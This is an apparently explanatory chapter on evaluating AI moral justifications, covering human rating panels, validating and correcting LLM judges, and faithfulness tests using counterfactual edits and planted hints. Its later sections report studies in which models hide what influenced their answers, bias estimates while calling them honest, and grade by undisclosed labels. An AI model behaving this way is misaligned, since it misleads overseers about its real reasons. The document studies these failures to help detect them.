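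A developer can also test a model without knowing the correct rating, by changing a morally important detail and checking whether the model's verdict changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 short scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. People gave cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" an average moral rating of −2.94, and cutting it off "to shave him" an average of 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two almost the same, at −3.90 and −3.82.

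### Ratings with the source hidden

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral justifications written by GPT-4, released in 2023, with those written by students. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained why ten acts, including a robbery at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 US adults, who did not know that a machine had written some of the answers, compared each pair on ten qualities.

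Participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten measures, including intelligence, trustworthiness and how much they agreed with it. Compassion, emotionality and bias showed no significant difference. The paper calls the overall effect large, but that describes how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and the preference itself was modest. When asked which answer they agreed with more, the typical participant chose GPT-4's on only two more of the ten pairs than the student's. For trustworthiness, the gap was one pair.

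GPT-4's texts were also about 25% longer. After learning that a machine had written one text in each pair, 80% of participants identified the machine's text more than half the time, and 70% said the texts differed in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate. Their study is good evidence that Americans preferred GPT-4's ten texts to the ten student answers, but it cannot show that GPT-4 reasoned better about morality than people do.

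In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 raters judged answers to 60 scenarios. People wrote some of the answers and GPT-3.5 models from 2022 wrote the rest, and raters knew from the start that some came from a machine. Raters agreed more with the models only on "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push somebody off a bridge to save five others. They agreed more with people on everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer, and showed no clear preference on less personal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar.

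The researchers asked raters separately about the yes-or-no verdict and the justification, but then averaged the two answers, so the result cannot show whether raters liked the models' reasons or only the verdicts. A developer should report the two answers separately.

Raters also agreed less with answers that they believed a machine had written. Suspicion may lower agreement, but Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may agree with an answer first and then credit it to a human. To test whether suspicion lowers agreement, researchers have to decide at random which raters learn the source.

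### The comparison with an expert

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

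As the word "perceived" in the paper's title indicates, the study measured raters' opinions of the advice. Raters who are not experts may miss a subtle flaw in it, and a comparison with one columnist provides little evidence about ethicists in general. Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying that such research needs "a grain of salt", given how difficult the column's questions are.

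Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out another problem, which is that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, and they showed the model an example of Appiah's style to imitate. They then randomly assigned 642 people to three groups:

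| What people saw | Choices in favour of the human expert |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

With the source hidden, people slightly preferred the model's advice, so the earlier result roughly held up. Naming the sources raised the human's share by seven points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points if the choices were independent, and a wider one if they were not. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is harder to interpret because the question changed. The first group said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful, and someone can find a machine's advice useful but still want to hear from a person.

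A pilot for the same study included a panel of scholars and clergy, eleven of whom chose between the two sources. They favoured the model 55.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 75%. The experts could therefore have had a clear preference in either direction, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that experts find the model's advice as valuable as a human's.

The choice of cases can also reverse a result. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In each, about 590 people compared moral reasoning by six models from 2024 and early 2025 with reasoning by lay people. In the first, which used 12 published scenarios, raters thought four of the models were better than lay people at identifying what mattered morally. In the second, which used 12 new stories that included irrelevant details, none was significantly better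 and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer on this question fell from about 53% to 41%. The second experiment also used new raters and new human answers, so the stories may not explain the whole change.

It also included answers from professional philosophers, which raters did not score significantly higher than lay people's. The ratings alone cannot show whether the philosophers' answers were no better or the raters could not tell that they were. The raters also did not agree strongly. On average, 73% of them chose the same winner in a comparison, but if eight or nine raters chose at random, the average majority would be about 64%.

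### Advice with and without an argument

People may follow moral advice without being persuaded by the reasons for it. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. Some saw the recommendation with an argument and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then thought that pushing was right:

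| Advice | For pushing | Against pushing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect, and the argument had no detectable additional effect. For ChatGPT, the 95% interval for the argument's additional effect runs from a decrease of about 24 points to an increase of about 2.

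Yet people found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with the argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without it (3.29). Those who followed the advice also found the same text more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from the moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice to escape a painful choice and afterwards find reasons for having taken it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

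A high rating for an argument therefore does not show that the argument convinced anyone. To test whether it did, a developer needs a comparison group that sees only the verdict. If as many people in that group change their minds, the developer can report that readers found the reasons plausible, but not that the reasons persuaded them.

This was a single, famous dilemma, and arguments may matter more for other questions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the questions had right answers, a conversation changed far more minds than a one-line hint. Krügel and colleagues also excluded people who could not remember the advice or its source. The final sample had 681 people advised to push and 588 advised against it, so the exclusions may have been uneven. This could hardly explain differences of more than 40 points, however.

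### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the panel's verdict for reasons the panel would not give. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for 300 of them, choose their reasons from fixed lists. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all from 2025, matched their majority verdict on 88% to 89% of cases.

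They agreed much less on the reasons. The first two rows of the table show the number of principles that both sides chose, divided by the number that at least one side chose. The other rows show how often two judges picked the same reason.

| Reasons | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | .420 | .350 | .687 |
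| Principles, duties | .265 | .235 | .478 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | .632 | .537 | .767 |
| Reason in justice cases | .727 | .648 | .760 |

The people also disagreed with one another about reasons, so most of the low overlap between people and models is not specific to models. The models differed from people in a consistent direction, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. In one case, someone says they need not pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

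All the human judgements came from five people with similar Central European backgrounds, so another group might give different reasons. The result still shows why a developer should ask for reasons as well as verdicts. Suppose a panel and a system both refuse to reimburse a taxi home, the panel because the company never pays for commuting and the system because there was a bus. When someone works late and there is no bus, the panel will still refuse but the system will no longer have a reason to.

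### A panel of three

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge two systems. Delphi, from 2021, was trained on ordinary people's moral judgements. The researchers' own system combined the verdicts of three models, each trained on a different ethical theory. Four of the 20 pairs of actions lacked the context the students needed to judge them. On the other 16, Delphi's verdicts matched the students' judgement 13 times and the new system's 14 times.

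One extra match is no evidence that the new system is better. The 95% intervals are 57% to 93% for Delphi and 64% to 97% for the new system, and they do not account for having only three judges.

The students' comments are more useful. All three said that neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. The researchers had expected the three separate verdicts to act as a kind of explanation for non-experts, but only one student thought the new system would help non-experts more than Delphi would. If the three were a random sample of philosophy students, their unanimous answer about experts would suggest that at least 37% of philosophy students agree. That is enough reason to add explanations and clarify the four unclear pairs before recruiting a larger panel.

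### What wide approval shows

Suppose a much larger survey found that 80% of employees approved of the system's moral advice. People could draw different conclusions from this.

Whether a panel's approval is evidence that advice is morally good depends on how reliable and independent its members' judgements are. Many people can recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of themselves, and a group can be more reliable than its members. If 25 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 15%. Without an answer key, researchers cannot measure how often panel members are right. The judgements are also not independent if the same fluent style impresses everyone.

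Others would say that approval matters because it makes a decision legitimate, whether or not it is correct. Experts cannot settle every moral question, because they disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist but could not learn from two who disagreed. When someone must decide despite such disagreement, the people affected have a strong claim to reasons they can accept. However, liking a text in a survey is different from agreeing to be governed by the system that wrote it. Hiding the source is sensible in a study of quality but defeats the purpose of a study of legitimacy, because people cannot consent to a machine's role if they do not know about it. Even informed approval by 80% is not in itself a reason for the other 20% to accept a decision that falls mainly on them.

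A bare approval percentage shows that a moral justification is popular, but it is weak evidence that the justification is sound. Majorities have approved of terrible things, and people's ratings can change when only the name above a text changes. Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgement to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. Human judgement still counts as evidence, and philosophers also test their theories against considered judgements about cases. Approval is better evidence when people know the facts, have read the best case for the other side, and still approve.

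If the sample is sound, researchers can safely conclude that 80% of employees at the invented company accepted the advice. To conclude that the advice is fair, they need an argument about fairness, in which the survey is one piece of evidence.

### Reporting disagreement

When panel members disagree strongly, their average rating can make them look indifferent. Suppose the 24 members of the invented panel rate how fair it would be to refuse two requests, one for the taxi and one for flowers that an employee bought for a client. The scale runs from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

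| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Flowers | 1 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |

The developer should publish the full counts for each request. For the taxi request, half the panel thought refusing was unfair, with a 95% interval from 31% to 69%. A larger panel would narrow the interval but would not make the two sides agree.

The report should also give the reasons on each side, with the number of people who gave each one. Some of the disagreement may be about facts. If several people object because they think the bus had stopped running, the developer can show them the timetable, ask again, and report both sets of answers. Seeing the timetable will not change the minds of people who object because they think nobody should have to wait alone at a bus stop at midnight.

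It also matters who disagrees. Suppose six panel members regularly work late, so they are the ones who would have to take the bus, and all six think refusing is unfair. The developer should report that as "all six", with an interval from 61% to 100%, and say whether it had planned from the start to look at this group.

The company still has to decide whether to pay for the taxi. Because the panel is so divided, a manager should make that decision and explain it to the employee, and the system should set out the reasons on both sides instead of presenting one answer as settled.

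## Using LLM judges to extend a small panel

The invented company's system writes thousands of justifications, far more than 24 people can read. Many researchers in this position add an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs instead of or alongside people. Kim (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Experts rate a convenience sample, and the researchers compare these ratings with the model's. If the two agree well enough, the model rates everything else and the researchers don't use the human ratings again.

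Studies often use LLM judges without checking them against people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 679 used LLM judges, and 254 of those (37%) checked the judge against people. The abstract's figure of under 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no LLM judge. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but did not compare them, although about three-quarters of these had used both to measure at least one of the same qualities.

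### How the panel's errors spread

If most of the panel overlooks the missing receipt for the £38 dinner, and the developer then chooses the judge that agrees most closely with the panel, that judge will probably overlook it too. It may then pass hundreds of justifications with the same fault, and the large number of ratings will make the result look precise.

Chance errors spread too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the share of texts that a judge passes:

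share passed = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*₀)

Here θ is the true share of good texts, *q*₁ is the share of good texts the judge passes, and *q*₀ is the share of bad texts it fails. If 80% of the texts are good, and the judge passes 95% of good texts and fails 60% of bad ones, it passes 84% overall. A developer who knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ can calculate the true 80% from the judge's 84%.

But the panel's sample may have contained only ten bad texts, of which the judge failed six. The 95% interval for *q*₀ then runs from 31% to 83%, and working backwards with those values gives a true share of good texts between 58% and 86%. Having the judge rate another 100,000 texts would not narrow this range. If the developer reuses the same ten texts in later studies, those studies will share the same error, so their results can agree and all be wrong.

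### Two validation studies

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, each of the 12 participants marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, and three language models labelled the same explanations. The right-hand column of the table shows the share that people passed, which is also how often a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them.

| Criterion | Average agreement between models and people | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
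|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 74% | 78% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

The agreement figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the models are a reliable substitute for people on every criterion except brevity, because a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have agreed with people at least as often. One of the three models passed every explanation on the next-steps criterion, and its 90% agreement there was the highest of the three. People failed so few explanations that the study hardly tested whether the models can detect bad ones.

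The same paper has better evidence that the models' scores are informative. In a larger and more varied set of explanations, those with high scores more often led to a working repair of the program. However, the same model wrote, scored and used each explanation, and a simple bug may be easier both to explain and to fix.

The agreement figures are also less precise than 288 human labels per criterion would suggest, because those labels come from 12 people reading 24 explanations of eight bugs. The 95% interval for the 86% agreement figure would be 82% to 90% if the labels were independent, and 67% to 95% if they carried only as much information as 24 independent labels. The real uncertainty is probably in between.

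*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used far more people. Its 288 participants each judged ten of 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, choosing the more persuasive argument in each pair. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 36 pairs, or 72%. Each pair received nearly 60 votes, so the majorities are fairly dependable, but with only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is 58% to 83%.

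On average, 65% of participants voted with the majority, which is well inside the model's interval. Two participants who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, but this does not show that the model is better than a person, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one individual. Bamberger and colleagues also report that, in 84% of comparisons, the model agreed with the other participants at least as well as the person it replaced. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that chose at random would have scored about 67%. The study is modest evidence that GPT-5-mini can predict the majority's choice on this topic.

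The number of texts matters more than the number of labels for validating an LLM judge. The sample also needs enough bad texts to show whether the judge catches them, as in Zhu and colleagues' check of model raters against 19 students.

A validation also covers only the judge that the researchers tested. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult questions. The judges could see the correct answers and averaged 96.5% accuracy. Their leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer, varied much more than their accuracy. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points. Each judge's leniency figure is imprecise because a typical judge made only about 21 mistakes, but a developer who changes the judge's model or prompt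 should still repeat the validation.

### Contested items

A single agreement figure can combine very good results on easy items with poor results on disputed ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, showed this by re-analysing three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people had rated how well 400 short messages described changes to a program. The re-analysis grouped the messages by how far apart the six ratings were. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha:

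| | All messages | All six people agreed | Ratings one point apart | Ratings two or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 100% | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| GPT-4 and the median of the six people | .41 | .87 | .51 | .15 |
| One person and the median of the other five | .65 | 1.00 | .79 | .34 |

GPT-4's overall agreement was .41, but it was close to useless on nearly half the messages. People also agreed less with each other on these messages, but one person still predicted the rest of the panel better than GPT-4 did.

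An LLM judge can appear to beat people on contested items because of how those items were selected. For summaries of program code that three people had rated, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating on the most disputed items was .41 to .45, while the people's agreement with one another was about zero. The researchers had selected these items because the human ratings differed, which guaranteed low human agreement. For comparison, He and colleagues put one person in the judge's place and used only the other two people's ratings to decide which items were contested. That person appeared to beat the other two by .39 to .48, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was only .26 to .30. The model's lead is therefore no evidence that it judges better than people.

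Newer models were not consistently better judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed more closely with people than the original study's best judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. The prompts were written for the older models, so better prompts might improve the newer models' agreement with people.

There may also be no correct rating for a contested item. For the invented panel's taxi request, the median was 3, a rating nobody gave. A judge that gave 3 would match the median but none of the 24 people. The developer should report the judge's agreement with the panel separately for contested and uncontested items, alongside the agreement between one person and the rest of the panel.

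### Judges that believe the explanation

Justifications can mislead model judges as they mislead people. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the explanation:

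| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. The main change was that the judges became more willing to accept any answer, as did the people who read explanations from the invented assistant Theta.

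Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with a plain justification and to 34.4% with step-by-step reasoning, but explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of questions. Gemini's rate rose less, from 61.5% to 67.7% with a plain justification and 63.5% with step-by-step reasoning, or six and two more of the 96 wrong answers. Open models' rejection rates fell the most, by about 20 points on average.

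Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges to be careful and having them solve the question first, but neither helped reliably. A safer method for the invented developer is to have the judge assess the decision in one run, using only the rule, the claim and its attachments, and then rate the clarity of the justification in a separate run.

### Correcting the judge with human ratings

Instead of using human ratings once to approve a judge, a developer can use them to correct it. The model rates every item, and people rate a random subsample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest estimator:

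corrected average = judge's average on all items − average of (judge's rating − human rating) on the subsample

This gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the subsample is random and the human ratings are correct.

Suppose a judge checks 2,000 of the invented company's justifications for false statements and passes 1,760, or 88%. Finance checks a random 100 of them. Of these, the judge passes 86 and finance passes 80. The judge passes seven that finance fails and fails one that finance passes, so in this sample it overstates the pass rate by (7 − 1) / 100 = 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 88% − 6% = 82%.

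| Method | Estimated share without false statements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 texts | 88% | 87% to 89% |
| Finance alone, 100 texts | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Judge corrected by finance | 82% | 76% to 88% |

The judge's own interval is very narrow, but it does not account for the judge's bias. The corrected interval is narrower than finance's. Without the judge, finance would have had to check nearly twice as many texts to get an interval that narrow.

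A developer who compares two versions has to correct the judge's scores for each version using human ratings of that version. Fiedler compared two language models' answers to biology questions and found that both LLM judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using a single correction for both models could make the less accurate model look better, with a seemingly conclusive interval.

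Statistical tests need the same correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores report too many false differences. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because such a judge adds little noise, so even a slight preference for one version's style becomes statistically significant. Arawjo's free software provides corrected versions of nine common tests and requires at least 15 human labels.

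### Choosing the number of human ratings

Kim starts from the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, *n*\*. The developer also needs *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If the judge rates *N* items, the formula for the number of human ratings, *n*, can be written as

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

For example, if a study would need 200 human ratings, the judge rates 2,000 items and *R*² is .70, then *n* = 2,000 / (1 + 9 / 0.30) = 65. The same formula with other values of *R*² gives:

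| *R*² | Human ratings needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| .20 | 163 |
| .40 | 125 |
| .70 | 65 |
| .90 | 22 |

However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least *n*\* × (1 − *R*²) human ratings, which is 60 when *R*² is .70. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if *R*² is at least .4, and considers a judge with an *R*² below .2 too poor to use.

Many judges would not reach a correlation of .4 with human ratings on the qualities that developers ask about. In the papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, the typical correlation was around .4 or lower for fluency and coherence. A correlation of .4 means an *R*² of .16, so the developer would still need 171 of the 200 human ratings.

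The developer has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and small pilots give unreliable estimates. A correlation of .70 from 30 items has a 95% interval from about .45 to .85, so the study might need from about 60 to 160 human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*².

If the judge is better on some kinds of item than on others, people should rate more of the kinds it rates less accurately. In Kim's example, a judge rates 500 items of one kind with an *R*² of .80 and 500 of another with an *R*² of .30. To match 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. The total of 94 is only slightly below the 101 needed if people rate the same share of each, so a developer with a small budget can reasonably use equal shares, which is simpler. With unequal shares, the analysis has to weight each human rating, or the kind that people rated more often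 will count too much.

### When a judge saves human effort

An LLM judge saves the most work when there are thousands of texts, human ratings are expensive, and the judge predicts those ratings well. It may be well suited to checking justifications for false statements, because finance staff's time is expensive and the rule for this check is clear.

The method doesn't help if people can rate every item, as with the ten claims in the invented survey. It also helps little when people disagree strongly, because no judge can then predict an individual's rating well. With the less stable correction that works backwards from *q*₁ and *q*₀, a poor judge can make the result less precise than the human ratings alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this kind of correction beats human-only evaluation only under some conditions.

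A judge can extend a panel to more claims but not to more people. If the developer wants to know whether employees in general prefer version A, the uncertainty from asking only 24 of them remains. Kim's formula assumes one human rating per item and does not account for differences between raters.

The correction also assumes that the human ratings are correct. If the raters overlook a certain kind of false statement, the corrected figure won't account for it either. And if the ratings only measure how much people like a justification, the judge can at best estimate how much they would like the ones they didn't rate.

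## Checks needed before a system is trusted

Ratings describe how people react to a justification, whether 24 employees supply them or an LLM judge predicts them. Before the invented company relies on version A, it also has to check whether the justifications are faithful, meaning that they give the real reasons for decisions. Then it has to check whether the survey result holds for other people and other claims, and finally what happens when employees use the system on claims that matter to them. This order makes sense because faithfulness tests mostly need computer time, while a trial is slow and a bad system can harm the people in it.

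### Changing one feature of a claim

The panel could not have known that the decision on the £38 dinner claim depended on its resemblance to earlier claims from the same department. The developer can check for this by changing only the department and seeing whether the decision changes.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the general method. The researcher changes one factor in the input, then records whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. For the department, there are four possible results:

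| | Justification gives the department as a reason | Justification does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Faithful on this point | Hides an influence |
| Decision stays the same | Names an influence that the test did not find | Faithful on this point, as far as the test shows |

The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as giving a reason. An employee who reads "Department: 12" in a line at the top can see the department named, but can't tell from that line that it affected the decision.

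*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so running each claim only once gives poor evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the system approves the dinner 90% of the time when it comes from department 12 and 30% of the time when it comes from department 7. If the developer runs each version once, the two decisions will match 34% of the time, and the developer will miss a very large influence. If the system approves another claim 70% of the time whatever the department, two single runs will still differ 42% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the department affected the decision.

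*Would this change your answer?* used 30 responses for each version of a prompt and counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the names "max" and "min" in the code were changed to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. The names make no difference to what the code does, so few people reading Gemma's answer would have suspected that they affected it.

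The invented developer could take 100 borderline claims, make two copies of each, one listing department 12 and the other department 7, and run every copy ten times. Suppose the system approves 800 of the 1,000 runs for department 12 and 500 of the 1,000 for department 7, and only 50 of the 800 approvals give the department as a reason. The department must have changed the outcome of at least 300 runs. Even if all 50 approvals that cite the department are among those runs, at least 250 others omit the factor that decided the claim.

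If all 300 justifications had mentioned the department, they would have been faithful on this point, but the system would still have been breaking the expense rule. The company would need to fix the decisions before working on the justifications.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, describes a way to test explanations. If an explanation names a condition as decisive, changing that condition should change the decision. For example, when a patient is ineligible because a trial accepts only stage IV cancer, the decision should change if the cancer progresses to stage IV. The developer in the invented example can add an itemised receipt to claims the system refused "because there is no itemised receipt" and run them again. If the system still refuses some of them, the stated reason was false or incomplete,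 and getting a receipt would not have helped those employees.

These tests find only the influences somebody thinks to test. The developer should ask finance staff for suggestions and try details that ought to be irrelevant, such as the employee's name, the time of day and the order of the attachments. An AI agent can also look for possible influences. In *Would this change your answer?*, an agent found odd behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, for about $1 to $2 per investigation.

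Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute. In the same paper, another AI agent had three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. One tool's output stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked.

### What models leave out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of this kind for models' written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading features to prompts, such as sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position. These features influenced the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning, as Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*.

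In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a detailed account is not necessarily faithful.

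Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the reasoning is classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Most of these figures describe the chain of thought, which users often don't see. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its answer. A developer who finds that a model's hidden reasoning is faithful therefore still has to test the justification that employees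 will read.

Young concludes that the models "systematically suppress" the hint in their answers. The keyword counts do not establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of a long chain of thought anyway. In either case, the employee does not learn about the hint from the answer.

Tests with planted hints are becoming less useful because newer models often ignore the hints. If the hints change only three answers in 500, there are only three explanations to test, and a low count of unfaithful ones is weak evidence about the model's explanations in general. Developers should always report how many answers the hints changed.

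In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found influences that still work on recent models. In one test, they asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate above a certain threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate to a donation to a bad one. Other prompts swapped the causes, so a model that ignored the donation would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

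The influence was often explicit in Gemini's reasoning. Claude's reasoning often described the estimate as honest while revising it until it reached the good side of the threshold. The answers users would see mostly omitted the bias. Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

In another of their tests, which is closer to the expense system, AI coding agents graded a file of texts, each labelled with the name of the model that had supposedly written it. In fact, one model had written them all. The agents gave higher marks to texts labelled with the names of more capable models, and mostly gave no sign of having used the labels. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. So the invented developer should not assume that adding "ignore the department"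 to the prompt will work, and should repeat all 2,000 runs after adding it.

### Predicting decisions from a justification

Changing the department tests one suspected influence at a time. The prediction task with changed cases measures a broader property, counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

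The paper defines two scores, precision and generality. Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions the explanation helps to answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. An explanation about birds applies to more questions than one about eagles, but it can be wrong about more of them.

On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, depending on whether it explained itself before or after answering. To check that precision would be lower for bad explanations, the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

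Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (.012). Raters' plausibility scores correlated at .388 with one another, so disagreement between raters does not explain the result. GPT-4 is now an old model, but this is direct evidence that a favourable survey cannot replace a prediction test.

Precision alone does not show that the explanation helped, because readers might have predicted just as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

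gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the invented company's employees predict 70% of decisions correctly without justifications and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other language models predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved these predictions for every model, by 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the vehicle continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

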